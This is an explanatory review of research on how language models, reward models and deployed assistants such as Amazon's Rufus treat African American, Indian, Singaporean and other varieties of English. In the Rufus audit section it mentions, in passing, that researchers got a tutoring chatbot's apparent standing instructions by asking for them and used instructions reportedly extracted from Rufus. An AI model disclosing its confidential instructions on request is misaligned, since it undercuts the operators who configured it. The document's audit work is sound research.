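Another model can grade answers without a reference text, but it may have the same bias the test is meant to measure. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred SAE continuations, even after text in AAE. A grading model with that preference could give a good answer a lower grade just because it is in AAE.

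Models can also misjudge tone. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a model and native readers scored answers in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet, and their scores differed by an average of about 4 points out of 12. One answer got 10.4 from the model and 3 from the reader. The readers' most common complaint was that answers were in the wrong register, often too formal for the conversation. Speakers in the Berkeley survey also noticed formality, though *The Invisible Gap* wasn't about varieties of English.

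Researchers can test a judge for this kind of bias. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, then had a model score them again. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring English. A similar test could score the same answer in both SAE and AAE.

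For ordinary assistants, which answer almost everyone in standard English, what the judge knows about the question may matter more. A judge that sees a question in AAE may rate a simpler answer as suitable for the person who asked it, and so approve of condescension it should detect. Showing the judge the SAE question with both answers would prevent this. Better still, AAE speakers could compare the two answers without knowing which version of the question produced each one. No published study appears to have done this.

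### Health, law and distress

Tone and missing detail matter most when someone asks about an illness, a legal problem or a personal crisis. The studies closest to these situations mostly vary something other than dialect, and no study appears to compare free-form answers to matched prompts in Indian, Nigerian or Scottish English.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of identity in users' writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, government benefits and salaries. It describes effects of race, gender and age, which writing can reveal without dialect. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses AAE in paired versions of 4,999 health questions, but it tests whether a search system finds the right doctor's reply, not what an assistant then writes.

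In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one marked by financial strain and the other by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models then chose from a list of answers, and their accuracy was 9.6 points lower for the patient voices than for the clinical one. In one case, eight models chose the right diagnosis when the clinical version said "no hallucinations". When the patient instead said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," eight of eleven models chose a form of dementia defined by visual hallucinations.

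The patient versions were also more than twice as long and usually added medical details. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added detail explained the gap, but they don't attribute all of it to how the patients spoke. The same doubt applies to ReDial's rewritten questions.

For emotional support, the best evidence again concerns stated identity. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took real posts about distress or suicidal thoughts and added a single sentence to each, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm a teacher". Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, replied to each version. They handled risk fairly similarly across versions. But when the writer belonged to a marginalised group, several models more often attributed the distress to hardships related to that identity, even though the writer hadn't mentioned any.

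Such a reply can sound compassionate and still misunderstand the person. Counting warm words or measuring readability would miss this problem. Goel and colleagues had a model classify whether each reply attributed the distress to the writer's identity, a narrower question than whether the reply was kind. Researchers could ask the same question about replies to posts rewritten in AAE or Nigerian English by people who speak them.

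## An audit of a shopping assistant in use

Researchers usually test how language models handle dialect by prompting them directly, but many people use these models through products such as a shop's chatbot or a tutoring program. A 2025 study by Harvey and colleagues at Cornell University tested Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app. Rufus gave wrong answers more often to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to the same questions in SAE. A missing "is" caused a large part of this problem.

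### Why test the whole product

When developers build a product on a model, they write standing instructions that the model receives with every message, and they may train the model further for the task. Filters may block some messages or replies. Many products also search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, both the search and the answer can contain errors, and *Out of Style* (2025) describes how errors in the search can lead to errors in the answer.

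These additions could widen or close a gap between varieties. An instruction to ask about unclear questions might prevent a misreading, while a clumsy filter might block a harmless message in AAE. Testing the model alone would miss both effects. Rufus also ran on Amazon's own model, so earlier results for GPT-4 and similar models were little guide to its performance. Unlike those models, Rufus could look things up in Amazon's product catalogue and customer reviews.

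### The five steps

The audit has five steps: choose a target, collect realistic prompts, rewrite them in other varieties of English, collect the replies and judge them. None of the steps requires inside access to the chatbot, so anyone who can type questions into it can follow the method.

Auditors also have to decide whether to question the real product or a copy. A program can send thousands of prompts to a copy, but the copy may behave differently. Harvey and colleagues use Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, as an example. Its underlying model was public knowledge, and they got what looked like its standing instructions by asking for them. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one would make mistakes that the real tutor doesn't. For Rufus, the team typed every question into the Amazon app by hand.

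The prompts came from 30 questions that Amazon had published, some as suggestions and some as examples of what shoppers had been asking. Six were about a particular product ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), three were about the shopper's orders ("Where is my order?"), and 21 were general ("What do I need for a summer party?"). These questions are much closer to what people normally type to a shopping assistant than a family letter or a tweet is.

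The team then used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based rewriting program, to produce AAE, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean versions of each question, and kept the SAE original. They made every version less formal in three stages. The jacket question in SAE shows the four resulting levels, with an invented typing error in the last row:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Is this jacket machine washable? |
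| Lowercase | is this jacket machine washable? |
| No punctuation | is this jacket machine washable |
| With typing errors | is this jakcet machine washable |

Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels make 720 prompts, or 120 per variety. Rufus consistently gave the same reply when the team repeated a prompt, so they sent each one once. They used a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after every question.

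What counts as a good reply depends on the product. Declining to answer is poor service from a shop assistant, but a tutor that is supposed to make students think should sometimes do exactly that. For Rufus, Harvey and colleagues labelled two kinds of bad reply:

- Unsure: Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have access to some information.
- Incorrect: Rufus stated something false. For a question about a particular product, the team counted a reply as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page, and otherwise as incorrect. For a question about an order, a correct reply had to link to the "Your Orders" page.

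An unsure reply is sometimes better than a confident one. When a typing error turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus replied that such televisions "are known for their vintage aesthetic". Asking what the shopper meant would have been more helpful. The labels also don't cover tone, so the audit can't show whether Rufus was condescending to anyone.

### Which varieties got worse replies

A "yes" in the table means that replies were worse than replies to SAE, with the difference significant at the 1% level. The team corrected for the number of comparisons.

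| Variety | More often unsure | More often incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | No | Yes |
| Appalachian | No | No |
| Chicano | No | No |
| Indian | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean | Yes | Yes |

Unsure and incorrect replies were most common for prompts with typing errors in a non-standard variety. Harvey and colleagues conclude that Rufus was less able to recover the meaning of a misspelled prompt when it wasn't in SAE. However, each combination of variety and level had only 30 prompts, and among misspelled prompts, the only significant difference they report is that Rufus was incorrect more often in Singaporean English than in SAE.

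The result for Chicano English means little. The atlas behind Multi-VALUE lists only 32 features of that variety as rare or more common, and only one as pervasive, so the program left many questions unchanged. The team reasonably kept the unchanged questions, because a speaker of Chicano English might well ask them in those words. But Rufus gives the same reply to the same prompt, so a large gap was not possible.

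Appalachian English is a better test, since the atlas lists 76 such features for it, 19 of them pervasive. When the program made so many changes that the team thought the meaning had been lost, they discarded that version and generated a new one, which may have removed some of the hardest prompts. Still, Appalachian English had no significant gap despite having more listed features than the other variety, which suggests that the kind of change matters more than the number.

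### The missing "is"

Rufus failed most consistently on the zero copula. When a question about a particular product contained "is", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases, or 6%. When the question lacked it, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%. In those 25 cases it ran a search and showed the shopper other products instead of answering the question.

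The mistake is easy to understand in a shopping assistant, because people search for jackets with phrases like "jacket machine washable", and the question without "is" contains the same words in the same order. Removing the question mark makes the two even more alike, but Rufus also failed on "this here jacket machine washable?", an AAE version that kept it.

That example also has an added "here", so the questions with and without "is" sometimes differed in other ways too. The 36 prompts are almost certainly only nine different sentences, each in four forms. The two groups add up to 144 prompts, which matches six product questions in six varieties at four levels, and the levels change only capitals, punctuation and spelling.

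Chance is still a poor explanation for the difference. If each sentence counted only once, and six of nine failed without "is" while two of 27 failed with it, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The audit is therefore strong evidence that these sentences gave the assistant trouble, but 69% isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate for all questions with a zero copula.

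The atlas lists the zero copula as common in AAE and Singaporean English but not in the other four varieties. If all 36 prompts came from those two, this pattern alone added about 23 wrong answers to their 240 prompts, raising their error rate by nearly ten percentage points. A gap of that size can arise without any hostility or stereotype in the output. A test for insults would find nothing wrong with a polite list of jackets that doesn't tell the shopper whether the one they asked about is washable.

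The zero copula can't be the only cause, because Rufus also did worse in Indian English. Speakers of SAE also drop "is" from the start of casual questions, as in "This seat taken?", and Rufus would probably have handled those badly too. The audit didn't test this, because its informal levels never removed a word. The problem would still mainly affect people whose grammar regularly omits the verb.

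Pan and colleagues also found the zero copula among the most damaging features when they tested models outside a product. But GPT-4o mini lost only a small share of its correct answers in those tests, even with all of a dialect's features present, whereas Rufus failed on two out of three of these questions. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but it fits the idea that much of the damage came from how Rufus chose between answering and searching. An outsider can't tell whether the model made that choice or another program made it first.

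### A copy of Rufus

Harvey and colleagues also tried the cheaper method of testing a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o mini instructions they had found online, which someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus, though the team couldn't verify this. Multi-VALUE applies some of its rules at random, so running it again on the same questions produced new versions. The team sent the copy 1,620 prompts in all. They judged only whether its answers expressed uncertainty, because without product data it couldn't be expected to get facts about products right.

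Like the real Rufus, the copy gave unsure answers more often when the prompt was in a non-standard variety, and most often when the prompt also had typing errors. When given the same prompt, the two matched more than 90% of the time in whether their answers were unsure.

The agreement is less impressive if unsure replies were rare. Two unrelated chatbots that were each unsure about one question in twenty, at random, would agree on about 90% of questions, nearly always because neither was unsure. The copy was also unsure more often for the same kinds of prompt, which is more useful evidence.

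The copy also couldn't have revealed the audit's clearest result. It had no catalogue to search, so it couldn't have answered a question about a jacket by listing other jackets. Harvey and colleagues say copies can be useful, but auditors must check them carefully against the original.

### How far the results reach

The main weakness is that a program, Multi-VALUE, wrote the dialect prompts. Harvey and colleagues would have preferred prompts written by speakers, and they caution that their results are evidence of bias against text in AAE or Singaporean English, not directly against Black Americans or Singaporeans. The audit's worst results were for Singaporean English, which also had the least-checked text because no speaker of that variety had checked the program's output.

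Automatically rewritten prompts can sound unnatural to speakers, and no speakers of the five varieties appear to have checked the Rufus prompts. For *DialectLLM*, native speakers of six varieties compared its conversations with those of another program, Trans-EnV. They preferred *DialectLLM*'s about 99% of the time and often found Trans-EnV's grammar awkward or wrong. This is less of a problem for the zero copula result, since people do say "This jacket machine washable?"

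Shopping is also a narrow subject with low stakes. Many of the 30 questions are hard to get wrong, because almost any sensible list answers "What do I need for a summer party?" Each conversation lasted one turn, whereas a real shopper who got a list of jackets could rephrase the question. Rephrasing would take a few seconds, but it would also teach the shopper to use SAE with the assistant.

Amazon has since replaced Rufus, folding it into an assistant called Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Rufus technology still runs parts of the new assistant, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent*. By Amazon's count, more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, so even a fault that affects a small share of questions could reach many people.

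The new assistant makes the choice between answering and searching more important. Shoppers used to open Rufus by tapping an icon, but now they can type questions into Amazon's main search bar, which has to distinguish them from searches. An Amazon vice president said that the way a user structures a search triggers the AI answers (*Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*, Bloomberg, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review). The search bar could easily treat a question without "is" as an ordinary search. Amazon may have fixed the problem, but nobody seems to have published a test. Anyone with the app could start one by typing in the six product questions with and without the verb.

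### Email assistants with search and tools

No later audit of a deployed text assistant appears to have compared varieties of English. In the nearest substitute, *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran laboratory tests of email assistants built like products. The assistants had to answer questions from an email archive, carry out requests over a conversation using software tools, and do office email tasks in a simulated workplace. The researchers used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the requests in four varieties of English, and a language model to make casual and formal versions.

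The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, the study's main model. The first row shows the score for the original requests, and the other rows show the change from that score in percentage points. A dagger marks changes that were significant at the 5% level.

| Request | Questions about emails | Tool use in conversation | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
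| Indian English | −3.9† | −14.7† | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6† | −8.7† | −7.0† |
| Nigerian English | −2.7† | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7† | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9† | −12.2† |

Chen and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, but seven of the twelve dialect results are significant, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The casual requests are a control that ReDial lacked. The model did only slightly worse on them, so informality by itself probably doesn't explain why it did worse on the four varieties. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a second model checked that the casual requests, but not the dialect requests, read like something a person would type.

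When the assistant had to act, formal requests hurt its performance as much as requests in Indian English did, and more in the office tasks. The difficulty with these tasks isn't specific to non-standard varieties. With formal requests, the share of office tasks that the assistant failed to start, using no tool, rose from 0.4% to 12.2%.

In the email questions, most of the dialect loss came after the search, when the model had the right email and still answered wrongly. The search placed the right email among its five results only 0.9 points less often for dialect requests than for the originals, but the final answers were right 3.0 points less often. Rufus, by contrast, failed because it ran a search when it should not have. Two products could therefore show the same gap for different reasons, and developers would need to fix a different part of each.

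An assistant's performance can depend heavily on the parts it is built from. When Chen and colleagues padded requests with chatter, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 26.0 points with a search method that matches words, but only 3.0 with a newer method. They tested long-windedness rather than dialect, but the result is good evidence that a model's score doesn't carry over to every product built on it.

These prompts were again written by a program, and they are a deliberate worst case because its rules inserted as many dialect features as they could. The results also varied by model. Kimi K2.6, which scored lower than GPT-5.6 Terra on the original requests, had no significant losses on the dialect requests.

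### Conversation logs

Records of real conversations with chatbots would avoid the need for invented prompts. De Timmerman and colleagues point out that most earlier tests on AAE used synthetic or otherwise constrained text. Their own material is real, but it comes from interviews between people, who don't talk to each other as they would type to a chatbot.

Suitable logs exist. WildChat, a public collection, has over a million conversations with ChatGPT in 68 languages, along with users' locations. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, and *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) warns that these users aren't typical of the public. Khan Academy has also released conversations between students and Khanmigo. But no published study appears to have sorted such logs by variety of English and compared how well the assistant served each group.

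Location would be a poor way to sort messages by variety. Someone in Lagos may write standard British English, and someone in Chicago may or may not write AAE. Researchers would need speakers of these varieties to label a sample of messages. The researchers could then count how often people in each group had to rephrase a request, correct a misreading or give up. People who write different varieties may also ask about different things, so a fair comparison would have to match requests by topic and difficulty.

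Even good logs could miss part of the problem. If AAE speakers have learned to use SAE with machines, the logs would record few failures because users had already changed their writing to avoid them. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to ask people how they write to an assistant and why, or watch them use one.

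## Tests of the training stages

Tests of finished assistants can't show which stage of training produced a gap, so researchers have compared models before and after training, tested reward models on AAE, and measured how models process dialect text. In the clearest before-and-after comparison, the gap widened mainly during supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training. Results didn't get worse for any group of speakers, but they improved less for some than for others. Preference training is also a plausible cause of gaps, because whoever judges the answers may know little about non-standard varieties.

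### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters usually say only which of two answers is better, so developers need a rule that connects these choices to the score, r, that the reward model gives each answer. The usual rule is:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks answer a is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if answer a scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

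Suppose answer a gives good advice in AAE and answer b gives slightly worse advice in SAE. On the advice alone, a would score 1.2 and b would score 1.0, so the formula puts a's chance of winning at 55%. If raters mark AAE down a little and the reward model learns a penalty of 0.4, a's score drops to 0.8 and its chance of winning drops to 45%, so b scores higher despite its worse advice.

Preference training can magnify this small change. A common method trains the assistant to favour high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting point. In theory, this multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the assistant move further from its starting point. If a and b start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained assistant will choose a over b 88% of the time without the penalty,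 but only 12% of the time with it.

The penalty's effect on training depends on whether it applies to the variety of the answer or of the request. If the user writes in AAE and the reward model takes 0.4 off every answer to that request, the difference r(a) − r(b) between the scores of any two answers stays the same, and so does the preferred answer. A penalty on the request's variety affects training only if it lowers some answers' scores more than others.

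Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is then based on how much more likely the training has made the assistant to give it.

### Before and after training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models released at different stages of training. (This is not the Yang who wrote *The Dialect Tax*.) The main tests covered nine models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two of them, Llama 2 and Mistral, had only been pre-trained, and the other seven were later versions built on those two.

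The models had to solve a guessing game from transcripts of Americans, Indians and Nigerians playing it aloud. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. An American player, for example, hinted at Steve Jobs by mentioning a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit. The researchers used only games the human players had won, and cut each transcript just before the correct guess. A model succeeded if it gave the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

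The pre-trained models had low success rates on all three varieties, about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from supervised fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned version | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

The gap between varieties was about one point before training and as much as 17.1 points after it. Indian speakers still got much better results from either fine-tuned version than from the original Mistral. Whether the training looks like a success therefore depends on whether a developer measures their scores or the gap.

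Preference training had much less effect in the two cases tested. Zephyr, made from Mistral SFT, improved significantly on American English, which widened the gap a little. Starling, made from OpenChat 3.5, showed no significant change on any variety, though its score fell most on Nigerian English.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of human raters, because Zephyr and Starling both learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat did learn from human preferences, but Meta never released the version that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two stages on that model.

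Ryan and colleagues also tested two models developed in China, with less consistent results. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Yi improved most on Indian English (7.4 points), followed by American English (4.0) and Nigerian English (2.4). Qwen's score initially fell after training because the chat version explained its guesses and hit the test's limit of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). With a longer limit and the proper chat format, it did best on American English.

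#### Did fine-tuning create the gap?

Another possible explanation is that the pre-trained model already understood American English better than Indian English. A model that solves only 5 to 8% of the games may hardly be following the instructions, so its scores might not show this difference. Training it to follow instructions could then make the scores separate, even though the training didn't cause the difference in understanding.

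In the same way, fine-tuning may have revealed a gap that arose in pre-training. Researchers could check by measuring the probability the pre-trained model gives the secret word, which could show partial understanding even when the model guesses wrong.

The transcripts also weren't matched, because the players described different words in their own ways. American hints may refer to people and companies that appear more often in training data. These differences could produce part of the final gap even in a model that understood all three varieties equally well.

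The same study found some evidence that small amounts of fine-tuning data can matter. About 13% of the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, an assistant built on Llama 2, was in languages other than English, although its developers had meant it to be an English model. Fine-tuning improved its reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. But only 71 of the examples were in Bengali, and the assistant got worse at a separate question-answering test in that language. Ryan and colleagues sorted the data by language but not by variety of English, so it's unclear whether a few thousand examples in Indian English would have helped Indian users similarly.

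### Reward models and AAE

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models, including some trained with DPO. It mainly used RewardBench, a public collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. Removing examples with computer code left 1,843 requests. Two rule-based programs then converted the requests and both answers into AAE, one by changing the grammar and the other by respelling words to suggest pronunciation.

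A reward model is accurate when it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This suggests that reward models give less reliable guidance on AAE, but some of the drop probably comes from bad rewriting. One request was for a partner's iPhone PIN, and the better answer refused to give it. Rewriting garbled the refusal, which now said that the PIN "should only be known to deh owner of deh device". The reward model preferred the worse answer, "1234", which contained nothing for the rules to change. Students who spoke AAE had earlier rated the respelling program 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

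Mire and colleagues also checked the rewritten text with a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE, based on tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. The better answers averaged 0.06 before rewriting and 0.10 after, while texts that people had written in AAE scored 0.39. By this measure, the rewriting moved the answers only a small part of the way towards real AAE.

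#### SAE answers to AAE requests

In another test, Mire and colleagues paired each request with two versions of the same answer, one in SAE and one in AAE. All 17 models gave the SAE versions higher scores on average, even when the request was in AAE. The difference was 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations for AAE requests and 0.39 to 0.96 for SAE requests, so the variety of English used in the request made little difference.

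If these reward models guided an assistant's training, they would push it towards answering in SAE whichever variety the user wrote in, as commercial assistants do. AAE speakers in the user studies tended to prefer written answers in SAE, so this isn't clearly harmful. The models' preference for SAE also isn't clearly prejudice against AAE, because a good reward model should give low scores to text like "deh owner of deh device". A comparison with equally clumsy SAE would have helped to show whether the models were penalising the dialect or the clumsiness.

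#### Text written by people

With the machine-made pairs, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to SAE, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. With these pairs, nine models gave higher scores to AAE, six gave higher scores to SAE, and two showed no significant difference.

The human-written pairs have problems too. Most are the tweets with SAE rewrites by crowdworkers described earlier, and the two versions often differ in swearing and formality as well as dialect. The tweets also don't answer a request, so the researchers had to give the reward models an empty one. A second analysis of the same texts compared each text's score with how closely it resembled AAE. Its results were slightly less favourable, as nine of the 17 models tended to score the more AAE-like texts lower. Still, these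 results are hard to reconcile with a general bias against AAE in reward models.

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less accurate on AAE because their training data contains so little of it. For the 13 models with public information about their training data, the data's average AAE scores from the same classifier were between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for the SAE answers in RewardBench.

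#### Ten newer reward models

For *The Dialect Tax*, Yang tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Yang paired the SAE and AAE versions of each ReDial question with the same correct answer.

Eight of the ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the two versions. Five scored the answer higher after an SAE question, and three after an AAE question. Averaged over the ten models, scores were higher for SAE in programming and for AAE in logic and planning, with no significant difference in mathematics. The effects were at most 0.25 standard deviations. The reward models' scoring scales vary greatly, so a few models with wide scales may dominate the task averages.

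Reward models built from closely related versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed in which dialect they favoured. One built on the pre-trained version favoured SAE by 0.41 points, while one built on the version already trained to follow instructions favoured AAE by 0.19. A fixed preference from pre-training can't explain this difference.

Yang also had the reward models score single words and word pieces as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words and pieces found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", generally scored higher than those found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is some evidence that reward models don't penalise dialect words in every context. But "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question, so the test gives little evidence of whether the models prefer dialect in a sensible answer.

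#### Do the reward-model results conflict?

The tests changed the variety of different parts of the text:

| | Mire and colleagues, RewardBench | Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that changes | Request and answers, or answers only | The scored text, with no request | Question only |
| How the AAE was made | By rules | By people | By AAE speakers |
| Subject matter | General and safety-related requests | Mostly tweets | Reasoning problems |
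| Result | All 17 models favour SAE | Direction varies by model | Direction varies by model and task |

The findings are compatible. A reward model could strongly prefer answers in SAE and still give the same score to an SAE answer whichever variety the question is in. In training, a preference for SAE answers would change how an assistant writes, while a lower score for every answer to an AAE question would cancel out in the formula. Yang used only one answer per question, so the test can't show whether the ranking of answers would change.

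The difference may depend more on how the researchers produced the AAE than on the subject matter. Reward models consistently gave lower scores to AAE generated by rules, but in both studies they scored AAE written by people sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Some of the apparent bias against AAE is probably a reaction to unnatural text.

Neither study tested the case that matters most to current users, in which someone writes in AAE and the reward model scores two SAE answers. When Mire and colleagues measured accuracy, they changed both the request and the answers. A useful test would pair requests written by AAE speakers with a good and a bad answer in SAE, then count how often the reward model scored the bad answer higher. A reward model that made this error more often for AAE requests than for SAE requests would be rewarding misunderstandings of AAE.

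Even a clear bias in a reward model may not reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above all but one of the 180 other countries. But the assistant trained with it didn't share this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions were rare in preference training. If AAE requests are just as rare there, a reward model's mistakes about them may have little effect. A general preference for SAE answers is more likely to carry over to the assistant, because it affects every request.

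### Tokens, prediction and gradients

Yang also looked for signs of a gap at earlier stages. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. "Building" may be one token, while "buildin'" may take three. If those pieces are less informative than the whole word, the text could be harder for the model to interpret.

Seven tokenizers, from BERT's to GPT-5's, split AAE tweets into slightly more tokens than their SAE rewrites, an average of 0.07 more per word. When the rule-based program Multi-VALUE converted SAE text into other varieties, the AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English versions also took more tokens than the SAE text, while the Indian and Singaporean English versions took fewer.

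Yang points out that this order loosely follows the incomes of the corresponding groups in the United States. With so few varieties, that could easily be a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that Indian and Singaporean English often leave out words such as "the", which makes the text shorter. Token count is also a poor predictor of accuracy. In the tests by Pan and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o mini generally lost the most accuracy on Singaporean English, which takes fewer tokens than SAE.

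#### Reading letter by letter

For a more direct test, Yang gave nine small models the ReDial text one character at a time instead of in the usual word pieces, without changing the models. If splitting text into word pieces caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

The paper is inconsistent about whether reading by character narrowed the gap in how uncertain models were while reading the two versions. The introduction says it did, but the results section says it didn't. In both conditions, models were more uncertain about the AAE version in 93% of pairs. The finding that the accuracy gap remained holds either way.

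The test shows that the way text is split when a trained model reads it isn't the main cause of the gap. The tokenizer could still contribute, because all nine models were trained on text split in the usual way. If awkward splitting made AAE harder to learn during training, switching to characters afterwards wouldn't correct that.

#### Prediction loss

During pre-training, a model gets a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Nine pre-trained models had a higher loss on ReDial's AAE questions than on its SAE questions, by an average of 0.56 per token. This means the models typically gave the correct token in AAE about 57% as much probability as in SAE.

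Higher loss means that the text is less predictable, not necessarily that it is harder to understand. ReDial's AAE versions are also more casual than the originals, and casual SAE would probably raise the loss too. The paper's own comparison with translations shows that loss can mislead. Per token, the Khmer translations of the questions were much easier to predict than the English originals. This is probably because tokenizers split Khmer into many small, predictable pieces, since the models can't have understood Khmer better than English.

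Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a similar pattern in ten open models using perplexity, a measure based on the same loss. Average perplexity was 243 for AAE tweets, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin, 71 for SAE and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. But a language model wrote the Nigerian Standard English sentences, whereas people wrote the SAE ones, so the low figure may only show that machine-written text is easy for models to predict.

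Models don't always choose the variety they find more predictable. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found Standard American English (SAE) more predictable than African American English (AAE), even after AAE text. But when they had to pick a continuation from a list, Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, while Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time.

#### Gradients

The loss also determines how training changes a model. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how much to raise or lower each parameter. Yang compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

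The gradients for two different ReDial problems in SAE had an average similarity of 0.57. The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of only 0.35, so changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did. Deleting 15% of the characters from the SAE text altered the gradient almost as much, with a similarity of 0.36.

A different gradient direction doesn't necessarily mean that AAE is harder for models to learn from, although Yang concludes that it is. These gradients come from predicting every token in a question rather than from solving the problem. Two SAE maths problems share much of their phrasing, so learning to predict one helps with the other. Learning to predict "gon'" rather than "going to" requires different changes to a model, even if it already interprets both perfectly.

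The similarity of the two gradients also didn't predict whether a model answered both versions of a question correctly. The correlation was −0.01 across the nine models and ranged from −0.13 to 0.19 in individual models. This is a reason to doubt that different gradients lead directly to worse answers.

Yang writes in the abstract that the disadvantage builds up at every step of the process. Yang is more cautious in the limitations section, stating "We conduct no model training" and accepting that the experiments can't identify when the gap arises. All of these measurements come from already-trained models. To find the cause, researchers would have to train copies of a model that differ in one respect, such as the tokenizer, the amount of AAE in the data, or who judges the answers.

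### Filters that remove dialect text

AAE may be hard for models to predict because their training data contains little of it, and developers' data filters may be one reason it is scarce. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Its makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene or otherwise offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier to estimate that this rule removed 42% of documents in AAE, compared with about 6% of those in the English associated with white Americans.

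Other filters could have a similar effect. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2021 study by Halevy and others, which found that toxicity detectors rated AAE as more toxic than equivalent standard English, even after the usual corrections for bias. A developer who discards everything these detectors flag will lose harmless AAE along with the abuse. Mire and colleagues cite evidence that language identification programs also work less well on AAE. If one of these programs labels an AAE page as non-English, an English-only filter will drop it.

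This evidence shows that filters can remove dialect text, but not how much this worsens the answers. Measuring that would require training two models on the same data, one with the filter and one without. The result is hard to predict because a looser filter would also let in more pages that mock or insult AAE speakers. A model trained on the less filtered data might understand AAE better but also stereotype its speakers more.

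### Overt and covert prejudice

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that human feedback reduced only the prejudice that models express openly. As Abdullah and Orji summarise the study, models described African Americans fairly favourably when a prompt mentioned race but linked text in AAE with very negative adjectives, and human feedback widened this difference. In September 2026, Abdullah and Orji reported that ten open models still linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with negative adjectives more than they did SAE, in prompts about tenants, neighbours and roommates. The effects were small, and only modestly larger than those of trivial details such as whether someone likes red or blue. Their study didn't compare the same models before and after human feedback, so it doesn't show how that training affects the prejudice.

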